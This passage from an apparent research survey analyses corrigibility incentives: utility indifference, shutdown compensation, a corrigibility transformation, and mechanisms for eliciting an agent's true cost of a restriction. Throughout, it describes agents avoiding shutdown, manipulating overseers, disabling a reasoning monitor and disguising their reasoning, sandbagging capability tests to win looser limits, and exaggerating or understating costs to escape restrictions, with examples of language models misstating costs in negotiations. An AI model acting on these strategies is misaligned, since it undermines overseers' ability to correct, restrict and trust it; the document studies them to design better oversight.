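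| **Total with ordinary indifference** | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Payment for the change of estimator | 0 | −1 |
| **Total with double indifference** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Double indifference* adds a second adjustment whenever the agent changes its estimator. This adjustment deducts the compensation that the new estimator will calculate and adds the current estimator's estimate of the correct compensation. In the example, it deducts 1 and adds 0, so the agent keeps its accurate estimator and takes the bet.

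The second payment must also deduct any later payments of the same kind. Otherwise, the agent could profit by adopting a bad estimator and then collecting compensation for giving it up. The agent can still gain from an estimator that improves its decisions. In the last version of the example, it switches to one that is biased but predicts the toss much better.

According to Armstrong, ordinary indifference is enough if the agent's estimators are *sequentially unbiased*, meaning that its current estimate of any quantity equals what it expects its later estimates to be on average. The second payment is then always 0. Suppose the agent values A at 10, and a test will show that A is really worth either 9.5 or 10.5, with equal probability. The payment for restriction X will then be 0.5 or 1.5. The average is still 1, so running the test doesn't raise the expected payment. An agent that learns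 only by updating correctly on evidence meets this condition, but one that can choose which beliefs to adopt may not.

### Tying the button to luck

A commenter on the double-indifference post raised a different objection, about a case where the agent's estimates are accurate but it controls when the change happens. In the example, an AI that wants paperclips builds a second agent and then goes to sleep. The second agent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each amount equally likely, and can make one paperclip per unit. It can also press a button that changes the first AI's objective to staples, and it can make 42 staples.

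If the second agent never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. Suppose instead that the first AI designs it to press the button, and make staples, whenever it gets 5 units or fewer. The button then stays unpressed only in the lucky cases, where it makes 8 paperclips on average. The payment is the expected number of paperclips when the objective doesn't change, minus the expected number of staples when it does, or 8 − 42. The AI's expected reward is

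$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(42 + 8 - 42) = 8$$

The number of staples cancels out. The AI gains because its compensation in unlucky cases is based on what happens in lucky ones. The AI is asleep and can't see how many resources arrived, so the compensation can't be adjusted for that number.

Armstrong replied with a clearer definition. In it, pressing the button starts a process that nearly always changes the objective but has a small chance of failing. The compensation should depend on what the AI would achieve if someone pressed the button and the process failed. In the unlucky cases, that is 3 paperclips on average. The expected reward is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5, so the AI gains nothing from the plan. It behaves as though the button will never work. As a side effect, it would bet at any odds against its objective ever changing.

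An operator who estimates a restriction's cost by comparing restricted runs with unrestricted ones could make the same mistake. Suppose A and B fail together 30% of the time, the agent learns whether they have failed before choosing, and it can provoke the operator into blocking A. Without a block, it achieves 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. If it provokes the block only when A and B have failed, it achieves 10 in unrestricted runs and 4 in restricted ones. Compensating it for the difference of 6 raises its average to 10, although the block did not reduce what it achieved in any of those runs.

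### When an accurate payment isn't enough

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a tiny side effect decides whether compensation works. An AI has a 10% chance of having the wrong reward function because of a programming error. It always obeys an order to shut down, but it can receive one only in a particular state, which it can avoid. In the worst 5% of cases, the human loses 50 if a faulty AI avoids shutdown.

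If the AI gets a very large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gains nothing. Carey then sets the reward equal to what the AI would expect to receive if it reached the point of shutdown and kept running. If avoiding shutdown would slightly reduce the AI's expected reward, it accepts shutdown, and the human can gain 0.9 on average. If avoiding shutdown would slightly increase that reward, perhaps because the AI can reuse the shutdown button's hardware, it avoids shutdown and the human loses on average.

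The compensation could instead match what the AI would gain by avoiding shutdown. But the AI would then always be exactly indifferent and have no reason to choose either option, so its behaviour would be undefined. Carey considers having it defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would then have to defer on every decision that affects the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

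Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later worked out when indifference is sufficient. They call a human *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. They prove that indifference, with a large enough penalty for disobeying, produces an agent that obeys the requests it receives and benefits the human, under four conditions:

- The plans that are best for the agent if no shutdown request comes also keep the human vigilant.
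- Those plans leave the agent able to shut down, along with any other agents it has created.
- Whatever the agent does, the human might ask for shutdown and might not.
- Shutting down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

The first two conditions assume much of what an operator would want indifference to achieve. Compensation removes one reason for the agent to influence the request, but the agent may still influence it for other reasons. In one counterexample, the agent gains from manipulating its overseer even when no request comes, so it manipulates the overseer and then does as it is told. The overseer sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, and ends up 0.25 worse off on average than if the agent had shut down.

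Carey and Everitt also discuss *causal indifference*, Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, which handles preparation better. The agent plans for a world in which the request comes and one in which it doesn't, and ignores its own influence on which happens. In the preparation example, an agent that gives the two worlds equal weight values preparing for A at (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5 and preparing for B at 9, so it prepares for B. But causal indifference leads to the same manipulation in the counterexample above.

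### Letting the agent refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids having to calculate a payment. The method deals with *updates*, which are changes to an agent's goal, including shutdown, that people send through designated channels. It has three parts:

- The agent can refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to give anything up to prevent one.
- For each action, it receives the value it predicts under its original goal *if it refused updates*, whether or not it does refuse. It gets a small bonus δ for accepting.
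- It cares only about this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action and before carrying it out.

If $a_0$ is an action combined with refusing updates and $a_1$ is the same action combined with accepting them, the new reward for either is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

where *Q* is the predicted value under the original goal, and the last term adds δ only if the agent accepts.

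We can apply this to restriction X by treating the block as an update. Suppose the operator will certainly order the block, the agent can disable the blocking mechanism but doing so lowers its objective's value by 0.5, and δ is 0.1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue A and refuse the block | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the mechanism and refuse | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable the mechanism and accept | 9.5 | 9.6 |
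| Pursue A and accept the block | 9 | 10.1 |

The transformed agent pursues A and accepts the block. Its value under the block doesn't appear in the formula, so nobody needs to know that the agent loses 1. If the agent overrated A at 13, the rewards for accepting and refusing would rise by the same amount, and it would still accept. It also can't gain by distorting its estimator, because it receives the reward before any action could change the estimate. Hudson proves a version of this last point for agents that learn a slightly wrong goal.

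Hudson's main theorem covers goals that place no value on their own survival. It also assumes that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has. Under these conditions, the transformed agent has no incentive to avoid updates, and it performs as well as the original agent until someone requests one.

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a target and usually triggered a shutdown request on the way. With the transformation, it accepted shutdown in 89% to 92% of runs, about as often as the requests occurred. Agents that received a small or large reward for shutting down accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse went out of their way to disable the requests in 63% of runs in one setting and 80% in another. The experiment supports Hudson's argument for allowing refusal. It is weaker evidence about the effect of too large a reward,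 because the agents with the large reward didn't learn to seek shutdown, although theory predicts they would.

In a second experiment, an agent that picked certain fruit received an update to pick only ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting worked about as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful. When fruit was scarce, agents accepted an update in 74% of runs with the large reward and 95% with the transformation. Agents with the large reward hardly ever refused an update, but they were less likely to pick the fruit that triggered one.

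Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, and they tried to disguise their reasoning 17% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, these figures fell to 1% and 0.1%, though the models still cheated about as often. But the prompt explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor, so the drop mostly shows that they follow instructions.

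The transformation doesn't solve Carey's problem of a detour from which the agent gains slightly. If dismantling the blocking mechanism gained the agent 0.01 under its original goal, the agent would dismantle it and then accept any block that still got through. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and that the operator must ensure the agent loses at least a little by interfering with updates.

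The agent also has to predict what would happen if it refused, although it is learning not to refuse. Hudson suggests sometimes making acceptance fail early in training, so that the agent sees the results of refusing. Without such experience, its predictions about refusing could have the same extrapolation errors as its predictions about other untried options. These errors could make it choose a worse project, though they wouldn't make it refuse a block.

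## When does an agent gain by misreporting the cost?

Armstrong's compensation formula uses the agent's own estimate of its loss. An operator who can't read that estimate has to ask the agent, which may give a different number. A *misreport* is a stated cost that differs from the agent's best estimate because the difference benefits the agent. Honest mistakes don't count. Neither do figures from an agent that has distorted its estimator, because those figures match its estimate.

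Suppose the operator imposes a restriction only if its safety benefit exceeds the cost the agent states, with both on the same scale. Restriction X, which blocks project A, has a safety benefit of 3 and costs the agent 1. If the agent states a cost of 1, the operator blocks A and the agent gets 9. If it states a cost of 4, A stays open and the agent gets 10. By overstating the cost, the agent gains 1 and the operator loses a safety benefit of 3.

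An agent gains by exaggerating the cost when its true cost is above 0 but below the benefit of the restriction. An agent that would lose 6 can avoid the restriction by truthfully reporting 6, and one that would lose nothing has no reason to avoid it. The agent doesn't need to know the benefit to exaggerate, because under this rule a higher reported cost never makes the restriction more likely.

### When talk is free

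An operator who expects exaggeration will stop believing high figures. Suppose a block has a benefit of 4 per blocked agent, and half of all agents would lose 1 from it while the other half would lose 5. With honest reports, the operator would block only the agents that lose 1, for an average net gain of 1.5 per agent. If every agent reports a loss of 5, the operator has to rely on the average loss of 3 and blocks everyone, because 3 is below 4. The average net gain falls to 1, and the agents that would lose 5 are blocked because they can't prove their loss.

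If one statement made the block less likely than another, every agent with something to lose would make that statement, whatever its true cost. In equilibrium, every statement that agents make therefore leads to the same chance of a block, however it is worded, and the operator gains nothing by asking.

Economists call statements that are free to make and impossible to verify *cheap talk*. In a classic 1982 model, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a conflict of interest limits how much such talk can convey. It can still convey something if the interests partly overlap. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the restriction's benefit is 3, and the agent gives that benefit half as much weight as its own loss. The agent then prefers to be restricted if its cost is below 1.5, so it can truthfully say "low" below that point and "high" above it. The average cost is 0.75 among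 agents that say "low" and 5.75 among those that say "high", so the operator restricts only the first group. No agent gains by switching its answer. But the operator learns only whether the cost is above or below 1.5, so agents with costs between 1.5 and 3 go unrestricted even though the benefit of restricting them exceeds the cost.

### When a low figure pays

Whether the agent gains from a high figure or a low one depends on what the operator does with it.

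| What the operator does with the stated cost | Misreport that benefits the agent |
|---|---|
| Imposes the restriction only if the benefit is greater | Too high |
| Pays the agent that amount in compensation | Too high |
| Retrains agents that depend heavily on one tool | Too low |
| Uses the costliest restriction as a penalty | Too low for severe restrictions, too high for mild ones |

An agent that wants to look compliant has a reason to understate how much it depends on a tool if it would lose more from retraining than from the restriction. The last row concerns an agent that wants to hide what it values. If the operator will punish bad behaviour with whichever restriction the agent rates worst, the agent gains by claiming that restriction X costs 6 and the block on both A and B costs 1, when in fact X costs 1 and the block costs 6.

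Repeated restrictions add another motive. Someone who does well under a limit or target often gets a tougher one next time, which is a reason to do badly. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Suppose the agent faces the call-budget example every week, with γ = 0.9. The operator cuts the cap from 3 calls to 2 for a trial week, and will cut it permanently to 1 if the trial appears to cost the agent no more than 1. If the agent does its best, it gets 9 instead of 10 in the trial week and then 6 a week instead of 9, a discounted loss of 27. If it skips the job worth 3 during the trial, it gets only 6 that week. The cut then appears to cost 4, so the operator leaves the cap at 2 and the agent avoids the later loss.

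The ratchet effect can also lead an agent to understate its loss. An agent that hides how well it copes with the restriction makes the loss look larger. But if the operator bases future targets on what the agent can do *unrestricted*, the agent has a reason to hide that ability instead, which makes the loss look smaller.

Pollution control has a well-known case of the same reversal. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes a 1977 argument by the economist Kwerel that firms have an incentive to understate the cost of cleaning up if the regulator charges a fee for each unit of pollution, but to overstate it if the regulator issues tradable permits.

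In the call-budget example, an agent under a cap may get more calls by exaggerating the value of its jobs, while an agent facing a charge can pay less by understating it. Suppose the operator wants the agent to make two calls and enforces this with a charge per call. Any charge between 1 and 3 works, so the operator picks 2, and the agent pays 4 in total. If the agent claims that its jobs are worth half as much, the operator picks a charge of 1. The agent still has no reason to make more than two calls, but it now pays only 2.

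### Forecasts of compliance costs

Firms facing a new regulation are in a similar position to the agent. They know their own costs better than the regulator does, and most would prefer to avoid the rule. Researchers can also compare forecasts of compliance costs with what firms later spent.

Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' cost forecasts with the actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. The study left out industry's own figures because firms might overstate them strategically, so these counts don't measure misreporting by firms.

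The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which Harrington and colleagues summarise. The US Environmental Protection Agency had forecast how much various industries would spend on pollution-control equipment. Its forecasts ranged from 26% below to 156% above what the industries later reported, and overestimates were more common. Industry's own overestimates were somewhat larger. The data are hard to interpret because they covered whole sectors.

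The most cited example is the limit on sulphur dioxide that Congress passed in 1990. Industry's early forecasts went as high as $1,500 per ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150. The gap is weak evidence that industry lied, because $1,500 was the top of the range and comparisons for this programme often confuse the average cost with the cost of the last ton removed.

Overestimates can also be honest mistakes. Writing in The American Prospect in 1997, Goodstein and Hodges pointed out that academic and government economists consistently overestimated compliance costs too, although they had less reason to exaggerate than industry lobbyists. The forecasters had assumed that firms would use existing methods to comply, but firms often invented cheaper ones once they had to. Ecologic Institute's *Literature survey ex-post costs* also lists companies' failure to account for innovation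 among the reasons for high forecasts.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation fairly well. Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution were consistently too high for rules based on economic incentives, which let firms look for the cheapest method. For EPA and workplace-safety rules in general, these forecasts were too low about as often as too high. Some errors had other causes, such as regulators changing a rule after estimating its cost or reporting a maximum instead of a best guess. Regulators also corrected errors unevenly, because firms complain when a forecast is too low but have little reason to complain when it is too high. Firms can therefore bias a regulator's estimate upward without giving any false figures.

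Later studies found a smaller bias. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports only a slight tendency to overestimate costs across 34 comparisons, and a similar tendency for benefits. *Ex Ante Costs versus Ex Post Costs of the Large Municipal Waste Combustor Rule* found that equipment to control nitrogen oxides typically cost less than the EPA had forecast, mercury controls tended to cost more, and the forecasts for particles and sulphur dioxide were about right.

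In public works, by contrast, cost estimates are often too low, because a low figure helps to get a project approved. Harrington and colleagues recount how the New York official Robert Moses deliberately underestimated costs, then raised the figures several-fold once construction was under way. Honest planners can underestimate costs too, because the parts of a project that look cheapest tend to be the ones whose costs they have underestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

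An AI agent, like an honest firm, could overestimate a restriction's cost because it finds a way to improve its fallback only after the restriction takes effect. Suppose project A is worth 10, and the agent expects to fall back on project B, worth 9, if the operator blocks A. It reports a cost of 1 in good faith. After the block, it finds a way to make B worth 9.6, so the true cost is 0.4. An estimate that later proves too high is therefore weak evidence of a misreport.

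### Bargaining between language models

In a simulated market, researchers assign each agent's true cost themselves, so they can tell immediately whether a stated cost is false.

In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained over a single item. The seller had a private cost and the buyer a private value, and both agents knew that these lay between 20 and 100. They took turns sending a price and a public message, for up to six messages. Each was told only to maximise its own payoff. Each also wrote a short explanation that the other agent couldn't see.

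In one conversation, the seller (Claude Sonnet 5) had a cost of 22.4 and the buyer (GPT-5.1) had a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, and each time the seller replied that the offer was below its cost. In its private explanation after the offer of 25, the seller correctly calculated a profit of 2.6 and concluded that it should push for more. The buyer inferred in its own private explanation that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25.

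The paper presents this one conversation as an illustration. Erdogan and colleagues don't report how often sellers made such claims, and they caution that the example doesn't show that the seller meant to deceive or that the claim affected the buyer. The ending is also odd for a calculated lie, because the seller rejected an offer of 26 that would have earned it 3.6, and got nothing. The offer came just before the last message, so the seller could only accept or reject it.

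*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty more systematically. Five models bargained over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 320 negotiations per model. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also rated how truthful agents were about their own price limits. On its scale, 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true claims, 2 withholding information, and 4 full helpfulness. When only one side knew both limits, that side's honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. Outright lies were rare, though in one case a seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

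Misleading the other side didn't seem to help. The side that knew less got 58% to 70% of the available gains, although bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will get more. The informed sides also tended to give in to the other side's opening price, so this result doesn't show that honesty would have earned them more.

Training for profit had a clearer effect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the gains. It got better prices, but its honesty rating fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller.

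### Strategy, confusion or imitation?

An agent can report a false figure deliberately, by mistake, or because it has picked up a phrase from human bargaining, where people often say "that's below my cost." Removing the incentive to misreport should stop deliberate misstatements, but it won't correct bad arithmetic and may not stop the agent from repeating the phrase.

Agents made many confused decisions in these experiments. In the study by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers in 13 of its 270 main negotiations, and in 11 of those cases it recommended rejection in its own explanation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, while the strongest group never did. Confusion should therefore explain fewer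 false figures as models improve.

Errors that can't benefit the agent can help separate confusion from strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) used an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no other bid can do better than bidding one's true value. The item was worth 90 to the top bidder. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. A strategic bidder would gain nothing by bidding above or below 90, so these errors look like confusion.

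The seller with a cost of 22.4 is harder to classify. Its explanation contained the correct profit, so bad arithmetic doesn't account for its claim about the offer of 25. But it rejected 26 at the end, against its own interest, which fits a habit of speech or confusion better than a plan.

All of these experiments concern prices. There seems to be no published study in which an agent states what a restriction would cost it and researchers vary the consequences of its answer. Researchers could ask the same agent about the same restriction under two rules, one that rewards a high figure and one that rewards a low figure. If the agent stated a higher cost under the first rule, that would be good evidence of misreporting. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour poorly, so without this comparison, a wrong answer may only be a poor prediction.

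### Calibration against autonomy

So far the agent has faced no penalty for a false report. Operators could penalise inaccuracy, but *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty may not be enough if the agent also gains from acting without approval.

In their model, an agent picks an action that will succeed with probability *p* and reports a confidence *r*. The operator approves the action with probability *q*(*r*), and the agent earns a reward *R* if it gets approval. A standard scoring rule penalises the squared difference between *r* and *p*. The agent's expected payoff, leaving out a term its report can't affect, is

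$$-\,w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r)\,R$$

where $w_C$ is the weight on calibration (accurate confidence) and $w_A$ the weight on autonomy. Without the second term, the best report is exactly *p*.

Suppose the operator approves anything with a reported confidence of at least 0.8, and *R* is 1. An agent with a 70% chance of success gets no approval if it tells the truth. If it reports 0.8, it incurs a penalty of 0.01$w_C$ and gains $w_A$, so it exaggerates whenever the weight on autonomy is more than 1% of the weight on calibration. With a 40% chance of success, the penalty is 0.16$w_C$, so it exaggerates only when the weight on autonomy is more than 16% of the weight on calibration.

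The trilemma is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its exact chance of success and get approval every time. It can have any two of these under a simple threshold:

- It can choose the best action and report honestly, but must then accept refusals.
- It can choose the best action and always get approval by exaggerating.
- It can report honestly and always get approval by choosing safer, less useful actions, if there are any.

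The impossibility result requires that the best action sometimes falls below the operator's threshold, which happens for any agent that faces tasks it can't do reliably. It also requires strict calibration, meaning that every report equals the true probability for that task. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time overall could report 0.85 for everything. It would be calibrated on average and always get approval, but its reports wouldn't help the operator tell good actions from bad ones. The model also assumes that the agent knows *p* exactly, that the operator doesn't, and that the operator fixes the approval rule in advance.

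An operator can still make the right decisions when some reports are false. Suppose it wants to approve only actions with at least an 80% chance of success, and $w_A$ is 1% of $w_C$. It can then raise the approval threshold to 90%. Agents whose chance of success is between 80% and 90% will exaggerate to reach the threshold, while those below 80% would have to exaggerate too much for it to be worthwhile, so the operator approves exactly the actions it wanted to. Raising the threshold works only if the reward is the same for every task and $w_A$ is no more than 4% of $w_C$. Above 4%, some agents with less than an 80% chance of success will report complete certainty.

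Training or selection alone can lead an agent to exaggerate, without any planning on its part. Lovén and colleagues prove that for a broad class of learning agents, whose reports vary symmetrically around an average, training on this payoff pushes an honest agent towards higher reports. In experiments covering 540 configurations, they used a payoff of this kind to pick the best of several model answers, and the results confirmed all five of their predictions. This fits what happened to the bargaining model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit.

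The theorem is about confidence in success, but we can apply the same reasoning to the cost of a restriction. Suppose the operator deducts *w* times the squared error in the stated cost. To escape restriction X, the agent has to state a cost of 3 instead of 1. This gains it 1 but brings a deduction of 4*w*, so it exaggerates if *w* is below 1/4. But the operator needs to know the true cost to calculate the error. If the agent escapes the restriction, nobody sees what it would have lost, so the exaggerated figures are the hardest for the operator to check.

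## How can an operator check or elicit the true cost?

An agent can escape a restriction by exaggerating its cost if doing so has no consequences for the agent. The operator can discourage this by charging for exemptions or penalising false reports. The operator can also disregard the agent's reports and observe its choices, or compare its performance with and without the restriction.

### Charging for exemptions

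Restriction X, which blocks project A, has a safety benefit of 3 and costs the agent 1. Suppose the operator exempts any agent that states a cost above 3, but charges it 3 in units of its own objective. If the agent states 4, it loses 3 to avoid losing 1, so it ends up 2 worse off than if it had told the truth. An agent with a true cost of 5 gains 2 by taking the exemption.

The agent does best by stating its true cost because the stated cost determines only whether it buys the exemption, not how much it pays. If the agent had to pay the figure it stated, one with a true cost of 5 would state just over 3. If the agent instead received the cost it stated, it would have a reason to overstate it, as *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) explains.

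The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973, extends this idea to several agents. The operator picks the allocation with the highest total stated value, and each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers everyone else's total. With one agent and one restriction, the operator is the only other party and the payment is 3.

In the earlier example, two agents share three tool calls, with jobs worth 6, 3 and 1 to the first and 5 and 2 to the second. The first gets two calls and the second gets one. Without the first agent, the second would achieve 7 instead of 5, so the first pays 2. Without the second agent, the first would achieve 10 instead of 9, so the second pays 1 and is left with 4. If the second agent claims that its smaller job is worth 4, it gets two calls, but its payment rises to 4 and it is left with 3 instead of 4.

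A fixed price of 3 shows only whether the agent's cost is above or below 3. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method for eliciting the cost itself. The agent states the most it would pay, and the operator then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated figure, the agent buys at the drawn price. With prices spread evenly between 0 and 10, an agent with a true cost of 1 gains 0.05 on average by stating 1, gains nothing by stating 2, and loses 0.4 by stating 4.

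Under this method, an agent therefore loses almost nothing by exaggerating slightly. The operator also gets too little in return for some exemptions. The honest agent gets an exemption 10% of the time and gives up less than 1 for it, while the operator loses a benefit of 3 each time.

### Kwerel's pollution licences

*To Tell the Truth* (Kwerel, 1977) combines licences and fees to stop firms from overstating their clean-up costs, as they would under licences alone, or understating them, as they would under fees alone. The regulator issues tradable licences and promises to buy back unused ones at a fixed price. It uses the firms' own cost reports to set both the number of licences and the buy-back price.

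For example, suppose firms emit *L* units of pollution, the last unit does harm worth *L*, and avoiding that unit would cost them 10 − *L*. The regulator chooses the *L* at which this harm equals the cost firms report, and sets the buy-back price at that amount.

| Reported cost of avoiding the last unit | Licences | Buy-back price | Market price without buy-back | Price firms actually face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
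| 8 − *L* (too low) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 − *L* (true) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 − *L* (too high) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Firms that have to buy licences pay least if they report the cost truthfully, because understating it makes licences scarce and overstating it raises the buy-back price. But a firm has this incentive only if it expects the others to be honest and is too small to move the market price. An operator with hundreds of agents could try the same scheme with tradable tool calls, but it wouldn't work for a single agent.

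### Where prices fail

A fee has no effect on an agent that doesn't value what the fee takes away. In the call-budget example, an agent with a cap of 4 calls has one to spare, so a fee of one call doesn't set back its objective.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose charging agents for permissions. An agent starts with a small set and rents more from a budget that refills over time. On one suggested scale, permission to read costs 1, to write 3 and to administer 9, and the rate rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. They concede that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so the limit has to be enforced.

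The proposal also rules out some combinations at any price. For example, an agent that has handled untrusted content and sensitive data can't also get a channel for sending data out. These exceptions make sense because a price of 3 protects the operator only if it covers all the harm. If the harm is actually 30, an agent that would lose 5 under the restriction still buys the exemption, leaving the agent and operator 25 worse off in total. An agent with a harmful objective may also be willing to pay the most for the most dangerous exemptions.

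The theory behind truthful payments also makes assumptions that language models may not meet. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that VCG requires the operator to find the exact best allocation and calculate each payment correctly, and leaves open whether noisy estimates would be good enough. If a model's values depend on its prompt, it may have no single true cost to reveal, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that honest reporting is then the worse choice under some prompts.

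Even a perfect price reveals only what the agent believes the cost to be. According to *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), an agent that considers only the current sale does best in a second-price auction by bidding its own estimate of an action's value. If an agent overestimates project A's value as 13, it will honestly state a cost of 4 and pay 3 to avoid an actual loss of 1.

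### Penalising false reports

An operator can also check some reports and penalise false ones. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, model an agent that gains *V* from a successful lie and loses *L* if the operator detects it, which happens with probability *p*. If honest and false reports take equal effort to write, lying doesn't pay when

$$p\,(V + L) \geq V$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, lying has a negative expected value once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. Detection requires the operator to both check the report and recognise it as false. If checks catch only half of the false reports examined, the operator has to check more than 40% of all reports. The 20% threshold assumes that an agent caught lying loses the gain. If it keeps the gain, the threshold is 25%.

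Penalising honest agents by mistake also raises the detection threshold. If an honest agent has a 5% chance of being penalised, it loses 0.2 on average, and the chance of detecting a liar has to reach 24%.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the idea with two agents built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. One proposed trades and the other approved them. When the trader could send only the proposal, approvals of borderline but acceptable trades fell sharply. They recovered when the trader could add specific claims that the other agent could check, which is good evidence for asking agents for checkable claims. Bad approvals stayed rare whatever the rate of checking, so the experiment shows little about how much checking is needed to deter lies.

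The operator can check some reports more often than others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a model in which the person in charge announces a checking rate for each possible report, and agents then choose what to report. To apply this model, suppose the operator compensates agents for a stated cost of 1, 3 or 6 and fines false claims at twice the payment. To hold the expected gain from a false claim at *u*, the operator sets the checking rate to (payment − *u*)/fine.

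| Stated cost | Fine if false | Checking rate for *u* = 1 | Checking rate for *u* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 33% | 17% |
| 6 | 12 | 42% | 33% |

An honest agent with a true cost of 1 receives 1, so rates slightly above the third column make honesty best for every agent. At the lower rates, agents with a true cost of 1 lie and the rest remain honest. Das and colleagues prove that, in general, agents lie if they would receive less than some threshold for telling the truth, and are otherwise honest. They also prove that larger penalties and cheaper checks never make the person in charge worse off.

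Their model is about fraud in benefits and credit, where an inspector can look up someone's savings. The operator has nothing similar to look up for an exempt agent, but could impose the restriction anyway on a random sample of agents that claim a high cost, and measure what happens. Honest agents in the sample would still bear the loss, so one that would lose 5 under the restriction loses 1 on average if the operator samples 20% of claims.

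Penalties, like prices, work only on an agent that is motivated to avoid them. The operator of an insurance scheme can instead penalise the company that deploys the agent. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) sets penalties so that the company never gains by misreporting which model it uses. Chen also warns against counting failures as safe behaviour, since this can reward unreliable models. In one test, about 36% of the output from Kimi K2.5 was in an invalid format, so the actions never ran. Similarly, an operator should review a missing or unreadable cost report rather than record it as a low cost.

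### What any reporting rule can achieve

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what an operator can achieve with *any* rule of this kind. In their model, the operator doesn't know the agent's preferences, what actions it can carry out, or what information it has. The operator commits to a rule that turns the agent's report into rewards or permissions. A report can be a statement or a test score, and the agent can hide an ability but can't fake one.

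Their first result is that the operator loses nothing by considering only rules under which the agent does best by reporting honestly and then following the operator's recommendation. The rule has to deter misreporting and disobedience in combination as well as separately, since an agent might understate its abilities and then disobey.

Payment rules can support only some policies. If two agents can imitate each other and each gets one fixed outcome, their total value must be at least as high as it would be if they swapped outcomes. Suppose a restriction costs one agent 1 and another 5. Restricting the first and exempting the second causes a total loss of 1, while swapping them would cause a loss of 5. This policy meets the condition, and any price for exemption between 1 and 5 supports it. The opposite policy fails the condition, so no system of payments can get agents to reveal their costs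 to an operator who will restrict whichever agent has the most to lose.

When the operator can only set permissions, the outcome depends on how the agent's ability relates to its preferences. In one of their examples, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent can see. The agent prefers a slightly higher number, and the difference is its *bias*. The operator caps the number the agent may choose, and a more biased agent needs a lower cap. The table applies this to two equally likely agents, one able to choose actions up to 0.8 and the other up to 1.

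| | Less capable agent | More capable agent | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable agent is less biased | bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | bias 0.1, best cap 0.9 | Each agent gets its best cap |
| More capable agent is more biased | bias 0.1, best cap 0.8 | bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | Both get a cap of about 0.71 |

In the first case, the more capable agent has no reason to hide its ability, and the less capable one can't fake it. In the second, the more capable agent would deliberately do badly on the test to get the looser cap. The operator can then do no better than set a single cap for both, so the test doesn't help set permissions, even if it would be accurate with an honest agent.

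### Watching what the agent chooses

Economists often trust people's choices more than their statements, because choices have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 20 language models. Each model picked one of two tasks and then had to do it. In one experiment, it chose between a list of items and a list twice as long. The work was either tedious, such as sorting words, or creative, such as writing metaphors. In the other experiments, it chose which of two questions to answer or which of two office tasks to start.

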